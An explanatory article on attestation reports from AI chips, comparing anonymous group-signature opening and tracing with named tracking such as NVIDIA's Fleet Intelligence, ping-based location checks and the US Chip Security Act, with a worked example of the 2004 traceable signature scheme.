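# Opening one AI chip report or tracing the chip's whole history

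## Chip reports, anonymous signing and the two ways to unmask a chip

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processors, or GPUs. Many of these chips can sign statements about themselves, a practice engineers call attestation. The chip signs with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the statement came from that key and that nobody has altered it since. Here, a *report* is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, configuration, location or activity. A *verifier* receives and checks reports, and an *operator* is the company or institution that runs the chip.

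A report normally shows which chip signed it. Since 1991, cryptographers have known how to make signatures that prove the signer belongs to a group without revealing which member signed. With such signatures, a verifier could confirm that a genuine chip signed a report without learning which one. If a report looked suspicious, an authority could either reveal the signer of that report alone or release a secret that identifies every report the same chip has made.

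### What a report contains and who asks for one

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues write in *RFC 9334* that attestation is meant to let one end of a network exchange know whether the other is "in an intended operating state". *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the steps. The manufacturer fuses a unique secret key into the chip. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash (a short digest that changes if its input changes) of each piece of software it loads, and these hashes make up the measurement. The verifier sends a fresh random number so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The chip then signs the measurement and its firmware details with a second key, which the fused key certifies.

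The verifier follows the certificates back to the manufacturer and compares the measurement with a list of approved values. On NVIDIA's GPUs, one of those certificates uniquely identifies the device, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), so a verifier that confirms the chip is genuine also learns which chip it is.

Proposals for governing AI would add more information to the report. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses signed statements of how much computation a chip has done, how many hours it has been active, which other chips it works with and where it is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests having chips certify how they produced a result, for instance that a given model came from specific code and data.

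Several groups want such reports. Cloud customers now expect "continuous, remote proof" that the machines running their work are genuine, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI*. For export enforcement, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assigns checks to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, exporters and independent auditors, though no scheme for accrediting such auditors exists yet. In one of these checks, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the signed reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. Under a treaty, the verifiers would be states or a body acting for them. Harack, Trager and colleagues work through this case in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

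### What linked reports give away

*Linking* means establishing that two reports came from the same chip, with or without learning which chip. A verifier learns fairly little from a single report, but a year of linked reports gives it a log of one chip's activity. With logs from many chips, it could work out the size of an owner's fleet by counting the distinct signers that share that owner, and the fleet's utilisation from the hours of activity. Chips that change software on the same night, or stop reporting at the same time, probably belong to one operator or serve one customer, and a change in what they run may show when a customer left. These are inferences about what a verifier could do with reports collected over time, and nobody seems to have demonstrated them on AI chip reports.

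Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that cloud providers already record chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network use for billing. Classifiers using that kind of data have distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. However, nobody was trying to hide their activity in those settings, and a report that covers only a chip's software contains much less information than a provider's records, though adding activity data would narrow the gap.

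Governments and companies treat this kind of information as sensitive. Avellar and Grunewald point out that US export filings are kept from public view for commercial and national-security reasons. O'Gara and colleagues warn that data leaving the chip could leak trade secrets and that regulators with too much information and power could overreach. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff for states, in which the openness needed to show compliance is believed to make them less secure. *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth and Tschofenig, 2026) considers a malicious verifier that uses the protocol to extract stable identifiers and device fingerprints. The subject is also politically sensitive. Critics of location checks have compared them to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US proposal for a mandatory backdoor into encrypted communications, while supporters reply that privacy-preserving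 versions exist (AI Frontiers, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

Some checks, however, require identifying a particular chip. An official looking for smuggled chips wants to know whether a specific chip is still in Singapore, but an anonymous report shows only that some genuine chip answered from there. If a verifier cannot link reports, it also cannot tell whether two reports came from two chips or from one chip reporting twice to cover for a missing one. Anonymous reports therefore suit checks on how genuine chips are configured or what they are doing, but they are poorly suited to inventories unless the design lets verifiers detect duplicates.

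### Signing as a member of a group

A *group signature* proves that some member of a group signed, without showing which one. It involves four roles. The issuer admits members and gives each the means to sign. The signer is a member, here a chip. The verifier checks signatures against a single public key for the whole group. The *opener* is the authority holding the key that reveals who signed a given report. *Protecting Privacy in Federated Time Series Analysis* (2024) gives an example in which the manufacturer of a blood-sugar meter issues a separate key to every device, a hospital checks that readings come from genuine meters, and an ethics board can identify a user if it finds anomalies or abuse.

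The manufacturer could easily make signatures anonymous by putting one shared key in every chip, but then nobody could ever unmask a signer, and a thief who extracted the key from one chip could sign for all of them. *SoK*, a survey of privacy-preserving signatures by Chator, Green and Tiwari, outlines how a true group signature avoids both problems. Each member gets its own certificate. To sign, it encrypts its identity so that only the opener can read it, and attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the encrypted identity belongs to a holder of a valid certificate and reveals nothing else. The verifier checks the proof, and the opener decrypts the identity if called on.

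Opening a signature amounts to accusing a member, so the scheme must also protect members from false accusations. Two of the requirements listed in the survey are that nobody, including the group's manager, can sign on a member's behalf, and that members who conspire cannot produce a signature that opens to someone outside the conspiracy. On a chip, these protections depend on who knows the signing key. Gloria Z observes that anyone with access to a chip's fused key can in principle produce valid reports without having the chip. A manufacturer that generates and keeps those keys could therefore frame an operator even if the scheme's mathematics is sound. Some schemes also give the issuing and opening roles to separate parties, so a chipmaker could admit chips to the group while a court or treaty body held the power to unmask them.

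Anonymous signing keeps the signature from identifying the chip, but other information may still identify the chip or its operator. An exact location in a report may be enough to identify the operator, and Gloria Z warns that timing and traffic volume can also undo anonymity. The hardware itself may identify a chip too. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel recognised individual GPUs by their hardware characteristics, without relying on a stored key, with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. They wanted to make location checks harder to cheat, but a verifier able to collect the same measurements could use them to link supposedly anonymous reports.

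### How much of this exists for AI chips

Manufacturers of other hardware have already deployed anonymous attestation. According to Chator and colleagues, they worried that software could use an attestation key to fingerprint the machine it ran on. The specification for the Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip found in ordinary computers, includes a scheme called Direct Anonymous Attestation, and Intel built a system called Enhanced Privacy ID into the protected-computing feature of its processors. Both derive from group signatures, and neither was designed for AI chips.

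*Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), the nearest work on GPUs, describes a system for collecting performance data. It is meant to show chip designers how GPUs behave in real use without revealing what any one user runs. The system encrypts each batch of data so that the collecting server can add batches together but cannot read them. Each upload takes a fresh route through Tor, an anonymity network, so the server cannot link one upload to the next. The researchers ran the system on 32 GPUs and simulated 100,000.

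Under this arrangement, a dishonest user can upload invented data and Tor will hide their identity. Anonymous signing could fill this gap. McDougall and colleagues note that NVIDIA's H100 could sign its performance data with its device key. The signature would prove the data genuine, but because the key is unique to the device, it would also let the server link uploads again. They add that anonymous attestation or Intel's system "could be used as well". They built neither, and their design has no opener.

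Proposals for AI governance mostly protect the privacy of the workload rather than the anonymity of the chip. Harack and colleagues propose a jointly verified data centre that can check computations without exposing their contents. In the computation-counting scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each chip shares its own public key in advance, which makes the chip identifiable. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published AI chip design that combines anonymous reports with an opener. The cryptography exists and parts of it have run on other hardware, but its use for supervising AI chips remains an inference from those related cases.

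### Opening and tracing in an invented fleet

There is no such fleet to take figures from, so this example uses an invented one with 50,000 chips and 200 operators, an average of 250 chips per operator. Every chip sends one anonymous report an hour, dividing its reports evenly among four verifiers. One chip sends 24 × 365 = 8,760 reports a year. The whole fleet sends 438 million, and each verifier receives a quarter of them, or 109.5 million. The stored past reports are called the *archive*.

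On day 301, one report looks suspicious, for example because its software measurement matches no approved version. The archive held 360 million reports at the start of that day. The chip that made the suspicious report also made 7,200 of those, but no verifier can tell which ones.

*Opening* means revealing the signer of one chosen report. The verifier passes the report to the opener, who decrypts the signer's identity and names the chip. Finding the operator then requires sales records or a register of chip owners, such as the one Avellar and Grunewald propose. The chip's 7,200 earlier reports remain anonymous.

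An investigator will probably also want the chip's other reports. *Traceable Signatures* (Kiayias, Tsiounis and Yung, 2004) pointed out that with ordinary group signatures, the only way to find a suspect's other signatures is to open everybody's. In the invented fleet, the opener would have to open 360 million reports to find the chip's 7,200. This would reveal who signed all the others, so all 200 operators would lose their anonymity.

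As a remedy, Kiayias and colleagues proposed a separate power called *tracing*, which finds all reports signed by one chosen chip. It relies on a *tracing key*, a secret specific to one chip that lets its holder test whether a given report came from that chip. The authority releases the key to agents, called clerks, who search in parallel. Acting as clerks, the four verifiers could each test the 90 million reports they hold by day 301 and return about 1,800 matches. All other reports stay anonymous, and the key does not let a clerk sign in the chip's name. Kiayias and colleagues concede that adding a way to lift privacy in order to protect it may sound paradoxical. Tracing does protect more privacy than opening the entire archive, provided the authority would otherwise have opened it. If the authority would have opened only one report, tracing instead gives it a new power to find the chip's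 other reports.

Opening starts from a report and arrives at a chip, while tracing starts from a chip and arrives at its reports. An investigator holding only a suspicious report needs to open it before tracing. One acting on a tip about a particular chip can trace straight away. (The literature is untidy about the words: Chator and colleagues often write "trace" for what is opening here.)

The signer can also lift its own anonymity for a particular report by *claiming* it, which means proving that it made the report without exposing its other reports. An operator might use this to show an auditor that a certain chip reported at a certain hour. In older group signature schemes, the signer could do this only by keeping the random numbers behind every signature it had ever made. A chip in the invented fleet would have to keep 8,760 sets a year. Kiayias and colleagues designed claiming to work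 without storing these numbers.

### Four questions about reach

The two ways to unmask a chip differ in how far back they reach. Opening the report from day 301 reveals nothing about day 300. A tracing key in its simplest form uncovers all of the chip's reports back to the first, including any made under a previous owner.

The same key also works on later reports, even after the investigation has closed. From day 301 to the end of the year, the chip makes another 1,560 reports, including the suspicious one, and anyone who kept the key can recognise each of them. The investigation of a past event then becomes ongoing surveillance, perhaps of an operator it cleared.

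It also matters which verifiers' reports a tracing key can link. If one of the four verifiers is a regulator and another is a cloud customer, a key that matches reports at both joins records that the two may never have agreed to share. A design could limit linking to the reports one verifier receives, about 2,190 per chip per year.

*Collateral exposure* means identifying or linking the reports of operators who are not under suspicion. Opening the whole archive exposes all of these operators, while a tracing key, used as intended, exposes only the chosen chip's reports. But a chip in a cloud data centre may have served dozens of tenants in 300 days. Even an accurate trace of the chip covers all of them, including when the report that prompted the trace was a false alarm.

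## Present AI chips and the US bill to record where each one is

Reports from the AI chips now in data centres already show which chip signed them, so no extra step is needed to identify it. A bill close to passing in the US Congress could add a government list of where exported AI chips are and who uses them.

### What an NVIDIA report gives away

NVIDIA's GPUs sign reports in the usual way, but whoever asks for a report can have NVIDIA check it. NVIDIA explains how in its introduction to Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data centres. Software on the server sends the GPU's signed measurements, called evidence, to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with the values NVIDIA recorded when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail.

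One of the certificates behind the signature, the device certificate, belongs to a single GPU. Two parties who hold one report each can therefore compare certificates to check whether the same GPU produced both, without a secret key or help from NVIDIA. The fresh random number in each report doesn't prevent this, because the device certificate stays the same.

A party that receives only the pass or fail result may be less able to link reports. If a cloud customer keeps the evidence and shows its auditor only a verdict with no device identifier, the auditor cannot tell whether Monday's and Tuesday's verdicts came from the same GPU. NVIDIA still can, because its service received the certificate both times. In Fleet Intelligence, the operator also sees the integrity result on each machine's page, so the service has to match verdicts to machines. Sending evidence to a central checker can hide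 the GPU's identity from outsiders, but the checker then has the linked history.

### AMD's option to hide a chip behind its cloud provider

AMD lets cloud providers hide which chip a customer is using. A feature of its server processors, SEV-SNP, encrypts a customer's virtual machine so that the provider cannot read it. The customer can ask the processor for a signed report confirming that the protection is on. Normally the processor signs with its own key, and the report includes a number that identifies the chip. The provider can replace the chip's key with one that AMD issues to the provider, and can also mask the number. A customer who checks the report then learns that a genuine AMD processor in that provider's cloud signed it, but not which one.

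The customer gets a small part of what a group signature offers, with one company's machines as the group, but nobody holds an opener's key. The provider could look up which machine the customer was using, but the signature would not prove the answer right. Sharing a key also brings back the risk that someone will steal it. The arrangement also has no equivalent of the method in Intel's anonymous scheme for excluding a misbehaving chip without naming it.

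Masking mainly stops customers from counting the provider's machines or recognising one they have used before. It does little against a regulator, who can ask the provider for an inventory. AMD's feature runs on CPUs, while most AI training runs on GPUs. The feature shows that a large chipmaker is willing to ship reports that hide which chip produced them, but not whether anyone would do the same for AI chips under export control.

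### NVIDIA's monitoring service

NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025. In an early description, NVIDIA called it "an opt-in, customer-installed service" and said that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to send data to a website NVIDIA hosts.

According to its documentation (NVIDIA, 2026), the agent collects the GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory use, error codes and utilisation (the share of time the chip is busy). It also reads processor, disk and network use, and details of drivers and other software. The agent cannot change anything on the machine. NVIDIA has released the source code, and in an offline mode the agent writes its data to local files, so an operator can check what it collects before sending any of it.

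Integrity checks run daily or on demand, but only on the two newest GPU generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Owners of older Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, get the monitoring without the signed check.

The operator's staff see the results on a dashboard. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the service keeps data for 365 days unless the operator changes the setting. A GPU enrolled for a year could therefore have about 365 dated integrity results on file, along with a record of how busy it was. The operator directly gives NVIDIA, the company that sold it the chips, the size of its fleet and how heavily it uses it, which an outsider with a year of linked reports would have to infer. NVIDIA also gathers what it calls anonymous signals about faults across all its customers and plans to use them to predict failures.

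The dashboard groups machines into zones such as data centres or countries, but the operator assigns each machine to its zone, so a "Singapore" label shows only what the operator entered. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service also estimates location from network delay and other technical measurements, which would be harder to fake than a label.

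On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional, for neocloud providers outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. NVIDIA says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency. The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far.

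BIS would see one day of data if it received an inventory, but direct access to the service could give it a year's worth. NVIDIA's wording suggests that customers would use the tool to answer an auditor's questions, perhaps by downloading an inventory and handing it over. EconoTimes describes the tool as a way for regulators and NVIDIA to check locations themselves.

NVIDIA could also use the history for its own investigations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that the company could not switch off GPUs it found in China, but could probably work out how they got there. This would be tracing without a tracing key, but it works only while the agent is running, and a smuggler can leave it off. A GPU that stops reporting gives investigators a lead, though it may just be out for repair.

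### How a ping limits where a chip can be

A location check does not have to rely on the operator's word. In a ping-based check, a *landmark server*, whose position the verifier knows, measures how quickly the chip can answer. It works as follows:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that this chip answered and that it answered after receiving the number.
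4. From the delay, the server calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. The verifier compares the resulting area with the place where the chip is supposed to be.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for 100 km of distance. If a server in Singapore receives the chip's reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km away. But parts of the route might use radio, which is faster than fibre. To set a limit that no cheat can beat, the verifier should use the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives 150 km per millisecond of delay and a radius of 750 km.

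Hainan, China's southernmost province, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so both limits rule it out. Neither limit rules out Kuala Lumpur, which is about 300 km from Singapore. Adding more landmark servers narrows the possible location, since the chip must be where all the servers' circles overlap.

The time the chip takes to sign also adds to the delay. If signing takes 4 of the 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 100 km by the fibre figure, but a verifier that cannot confirm the signing time has to keep the larger circle. Slow networks also make the circle larger. An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make a distant chip look close unless someone has stolen the chip's key and signs from nearby.

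The verifier can time a chip's answer without knowing which chip sent it, and needs the chip's identity only to look up where it should be. If all the chips licensed for one country were instead put into one signing group, an anonymous answer could show, for example, that some chip licensed for Singapore is near Singapore. To confirm that all of them are, the verifier would still need a way to detect one chip answering twice. This scheme is inferred from how group signatures work, and the proposals before Congress do not include it.

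### What the Chip Security Act would allow

The Chip Security Act is meant to detect AI chips that buyers divert to countries where US law forbids exporting them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers containing NVIDIA chips into China.

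The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026. Three months later, a Republican congressman from Michigan offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported data-centre AI chips. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the Secretary names.

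The Secretary could choose ping-based checks, periodic on-site audits, or periodic "attestations" by a US-headquartered company that it can account for all its chips. An attestation here is a statement by a company, not a report signed by a chip. The Secretary could also accept any other method that shows "with significant confidence" that the chip is not somewhere forbidden, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

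Under Huizenga's text, the final rule may require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it is allowed to be, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs. Under that rule alone, BIS would hear about a chip only after such a failure. But the enforcement clause also allows the Secretary to keep a record of covered chips that includes "the location and current end-user of each such product". To fill the record, the Secretary may demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, overseeing, distributing or exporting the chips, even without suspecting wrongdoing.

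The bill allows the Secretary to keep such a record but does not require it. It also does not specify how much history the record would contain. If BIS overwrote the old location each time a chip moved, it would have only the latest one. However, investigators trying to find out how a chip reached China would want its earlier locations and owners, and the bill does not stop BIS from keeping them or set a date for deleting them. The bill also leaves "end-user" undefined. For a rented GPU, the term might mean only the cloud company, or it might include the company's tenants.

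Huizenga addressed confidentiality only in part. The Secretary must "prioritize mitigation of confidentiality and cybersecurity risk" when later considering enhanced mechanisms, but this duty does not cover the first round of mechanisms or the record. For the first round, the Secretary must consult privacy experts, among others, and propose ways to apply the rules in countries with data privacy laws. The text also carries over a clause from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that limits public release of information companies give the government. Competitors therefore could not get the record simply by asking for it, though officials could still search it.

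The requirements apply to exports. Under a rule of construction, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to apply them to chips in the United States. This is weaker than a ban because the Secretary keeps any other legal powers, but American data centres would not have to take part under this measure. Under the same rule, the section does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches, geofencing (software that disables a chip outside a permitted area) or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

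By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The chip measures still needed the backing of Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, who first signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act is likely to become law if it stays in the bill.

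The final wording of the Chip Security Act was not yet known on 4 December, when negotiators were expected to release the package within days. Faisal describes the Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which fits Huizenga's text but does not show whether the power to keep a record survived. As of 5 December 2026, that power is in a proposed amendment, not in any law.

### The case for one central system, and the objections

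*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, compares methods by whether a regulator can verify the result, how accurate and secure they are, and how easy they are to repeat. Pings did better than other remote ways of locating a chip, and better than inventory software, video inspections or having owners mail chips in. Physical inspections also did well, but their cost rises faster as the number of chips grows. CSET therefore favours a central ping system, with inspectors following up the leads it produces.

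At first, each company would choose its own method, and BIS could impose one after a period of testing. But from the outset, CSET wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting when it is somewhere else, even after several changes of owner. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers.

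Having a body follow each chip through every sale would fix a weakness in leaving reporting to owners. A company that sells its chips to a smuggler has strong reason not to report them missing, and the next owner may not know about the duty to report. But the body would also have a history of each chip that no single owner had.

CSET expects a location system to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial" price. It also concludes that such systems have significant shortcomings that limit their net value and have received too little attention. Some limits come from the ping itself. The circle can take in several countries, a chip that is switched off cannot respond, and an inspector cannot tell from a failed check whether the cause was theft or a bad connection. That last problem matters for innocent operators, because with tens of thousands of chips, even a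 small rate of failed checks would put many chips under suspicion.

Companies worry about delay and extra paperwork. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American computer supplier with a hub in Malaysia. He was discussing new US licensing rules for Malaysia and four other countries, not the Chip Security Act. He said honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance, and he feared "vilifying an entire region". But he would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. A company like his may accept the loss of privacy from a named record of its chips if it gets licences faster. Huizenga's text could add to that incentive, because it allows the Secretary to recommend looser export rules for chips that have these mechanisms.

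It has become harder to dispute that the tracking is technically feasible. In November 2026, Newsroom America relayed an MIT Technology Review report that NVIDIA had privately told Bill Foster, a congressman behind the bill, that the tracking was technically doable. The chip industry was opposing the bill at the time. Three weeks later, NVIDIA made its own monitoring service compulsory for some customers. The Secretary could waive the requirements after finding that they unduly burden American competitiveness and giving Congress 30 days' notice.

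Critics object that any channel for checking on a chip may become a channel for controlling it. They have compared location checks to the Clipper Chip for this reason, and NVIDIA has responded to the same fear by denying that its chips have kill switches or backdoors. A ping does not require control of the chip. The chip signs a number and returns it, and the server sends no instruction to the rest of the machine. Bugs in the signing software could still give an attacker a way in, so the objection applies to a ping too, though much less than to a remote off switch.

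The record is a security risk too, and limits on kill switches don't reduce that risk. A list of where the most advanced AI chips are and who uses them would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service or a thief. Keeping the record in one place makes it easier to guard but increases the damage from a single breach. Foreign governments may dislike the list even if it never leaks. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China opposes the three measures. A friendly government might also object to Washington holding a register of data centres in its country.

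Other critics think the bill is too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) discusses the version the House committee passed in March. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections need only be "periodic", a word Huizenga's text still uses, so an operator could see one coming and move its chips. She considers this worse than the surprise inspections used for nuclear sites. She also thinks the deadlines are far too long, though she notes that they are upper limits and that the Commerce Department could move faster. Pings can be sent at any hour at little extra cost, so her complaint about inspections also supports CSET's system, though more frequent pings would make the record more detailed.

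### A record that leaves nothing to open

In this version of the hypothetical fleet of 50,000 chips and 200 operators, all the chips are abroad. A central body pings each chip once a day and stores the response under the chip's name. By the start of day 301, the body has 15 million entries, 300 for each chip.

Then one chip fails its check. An official enters its serial number and sees its last 300 locations and any changes of owner. Because the reports are named, the official can do this without opening a signature, releasing a tracing key or getting anyone's help. The official could have made the same search on day 200, when nobody suspected anything, and could make it for the other 49,999 chips too. If the reports were anonymous, an authority would have to use a secret key to find out who signed, and a court or a second key-holder could block this.

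Such a record goes back to the oldest entry that the central body has not deleted. It includes reports from every landmark server, because the servers all send them to the same file. All 200 operators are in it from the first day, including the 199 who have nothing to do with the failed check. The collection does not depend on the investigation, so it would continue after the investigation ended.

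There is a good argument for accepting this when tracking exports. Officials need to know where a particular chip has gone, and they can simply look it up in a named record. There is no opener to bribe and no doubt about duplicates. But officials may need less information than the record holds. Elizabeth Warren, a senator who supports all three bills, told the hearing that each exported chip should be tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to". BIS does not need a dated list of addresses and end-users to learn the country.

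The central body could store only the latest successful ping for each chip and tell BIS only about failures. Investigators would then lose the earlier pings from a chip that disappeared, which are often what they most want. If the central body kept those pings but did not share them, operators would be relying on that body's discretion and on the law. Huizenga's text would give them little legal protection, because the Secretary could demand the pings from anyone involved in overseeing exported chips.

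## The 2004 traceable signature scheme: opening, tracing and claiming

If opening is the only tool, an investigator can find a suspect chip's other reports only by having the whole archive opened, which exposes every innocent operator. Kiayias and colleagues also objected that this scales badly, because a single authority has to open all the signatures even when they are stored in many places.

An opener could share the work by giving helpers copies of its key, but each helper could then open any report. Giving them a tracing key instead lets them find only one member's signatures. Kiayias and colleagues built the scheme on a group signature design from 2000, adding only a constant overhead. They intended it for users of anonymous systems, such as networks that shuffle messages to hide who sent them. Applying the scheme to AI chips, with each chip as a member, extends the published design.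 *Lacan* (2026), a design for an anonymous network, uses the same division of powers, with separate procedures for opening a signature, revealing a tracing key and tracing with it.

### Joining the group

The scheme calculates with remainders. Working modulo 23, for example, means dividing every result by 23 and keeping the remainder, so 5 × 7 = 35 becomes 12. The real scheme works modulo n, the product of two very large prime numbers. The group manager, which both admits members and opens signatures, keeps the two primes secret. It publishes n and some fixed numbers called a, a0, b, g, h and y. It also holds the opening secret z, which satisfies y = g^z. (Kiayias and colleagues write this secret as x, a letter they also use for the tracing key.)

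A chip joins in four steps:

1. The chip picks a random number and sends the manager a sealed version of it. The manager replies with a random number of its own, and the chip combines the two to get x′. Neither side could choose x′, and only the chip knows it.
2. The chip sends the manager b^x′ and proves that it calculated this correctly. The manager cannot work back from b^x′ to x′.
3. The manager picks a prime number e and a tracing key x, and calculates the number A that satisfies A^e = a0·a^x·b^x′.
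4. The manager sends A, e and x to the chip and keeps a record of the exchange.

The chip's certificate consists of A, e, x and x′. The manager finds A by taking an e-th root modulo n, which is easy for anyone who knows the two prime factors of n. Under the *strong RSA assumption*, nobody without those primes can find any root of a given number modulo n in a reasonable time, so a chip cannot make its own certificate.

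Several chips might still pool their certificates to make a new one that belongs to none of them. Kiayias and colleagues prove that this would be about as hard as breaking the strong RSA assumption. An attacker who could use K certificates to produce another with probability p could use the same method to break strong RSA with probability at least p/2K.

| Secret | Who knows it | What it allows |
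|---|---|---|
| The two primes behind n | Manager | Issuing certificates |
| z | Manager, as opener | Opening any report |
| x | Chip and manager, plus the clerks once the manager releases it | Finding this chip's reports |
| x′ | Chip only | Signing (with the rest of the certificate) and claiming |

The last row holds only if the chip really does generate its share of x′, rather than receiving x′ from the manufacturer.

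### What the chip puts in a report

For each report, the chip picks three fresh random numbers, r, k and k′, and calculates seven values:

- T1 = A·y^r and T2 = g^r, which the opener uses
- T3 = g^e·h^r, which fixes e without showing it
- T4 = g^(xk) and T5 = g^k, which the clerks use for tracing
- T6 = g^(x′k′) and T7 = g^k′, which the chip uses for claiming

The chip then adds a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a valid certificate and that all seven values come from that certificate. Without this proof, a dishonest chip could put a genuine A into T1 and random numbers into T4 and T5, and no tracing key would find its report. The chip also mixes the report's content into the proof, so nobody can attach the proof to a different report.

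Because r, k and k′ are new each time, two reports from the same chip share no visible value. But if the chip's random number generator failed and produced the same k twice, both reports would contain the same T4 and T5, and anyone could link them.

### Opening one report

T1 is the chip's A multiplied by a random factor, y^r. Since y = g^z, that factor equals g^(zr), which is the same as T2^z. The opener knows z, so it can calculate T2^z and divide it out:

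A = T1 / T2^z

It then looks up A in the joining records to find the chip.

As an example with small numbers, suppose the modulus is 23, g = 2 and the opener's secret is z = 4, so y = 2^4 = 16. A chip with A = 9 picks r = 6. It calculates T2 = 2^6 = 64, which is 18 modulo 23, and y^r = 16^6, which reduces to 4. T1 is then 9 × 4 = 36, which reduces to 13. To recover A, the opener raises T2 to the power z, getting 18^4, which reduces to 4, and divides T1 by the result. Dividing 13 by 4 modulo 23 gives 9, because 9 × 4 = 36 reduces to 13.

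In its next report the chip picks r = 3 and sends T1 = 18 and T2 = 8. This pair looks unrelated to the first, but the opener calculates 8^4, which reduces to 2, and gets 18 / 2 = 9 again.

A verifier who learns from the opener that this chip's A is 9 still cannot recognise the chip's other reports. To check whether another T1 contains the same A, the verifier would need z to remove the random factor. Opening one report therefore exposes only that report, although the opener is mathematically able to open any report. Some later schemes restrict which reports the opener can open, based on their content.

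### Tracing one chip

To trace a chip, the manager looks up its x in the joining records and gives it to the clerks. For each stored report, a clerk raises T5 to the power x and checks whether the result is T4:

T5^x = (g^k)^x = g^(xk) = T4

The random k does not matter, because it is in both values. Suppose the modulus is again 23, g is 2 and the chip under investigation has x = 3. A clerk tests three reports:

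| T5 | T4 | T5^3 | Remainder after dividing by 23 | From this chip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 4,096 | 2 | Yes |
| 13 | 12 | 2,197 | 12 | Yes |
| 18 | 3 | 5,832 | 13 | No |

The first two reports come from the same chip, which picked k = 4 for one and k = 7 for the other. The third comes from a chip with x = 5, and 18^5 leaves a remainder of 3. The clerk learns only that the third report is not from the chip with x = 3.

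With a modulus this small, anyone could find x by trying every exponent. With a full-size modulus, finding x from T5 and T4 is the *discrete logarithm problem*, which ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. The scheme also assumes that a verifier cannot feasibly tell whether two reports contain the same unknown x. This assumption is called *decisional Diffie–Hellman*.

Each test requires fetching the report and doing one exponentiation. If a test took a millisecond, one processor core could search one verifier's 90 million reports from the invented fleet in 25 hours. No verifier has to give its archive to other verifiers or to the manager.

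A manager could send the clerks the key x without a name, and they would learn which reports belong together but not which chip sent them. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025) describes a related system in which an authority publishes a secret that lets anyone link all of one user's tags without revealing the user. For chips, though, the pattern of activity in a few thousand linked reports may be enough to identify the operator.

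A clerk with x cannot sign as the chip, because signing also requires x′. But it can fake part of a report. With x = 3, it could choose T5 = 4 and calculate T4 = 4^3 = 64, which becomes 18. This pair would pass the test, but the clerk could not produce the proof that goes with it. A careful clerk therefore checks the proof in each report before counting a match. Otherwise, anyone who has seen x could plant evidence.

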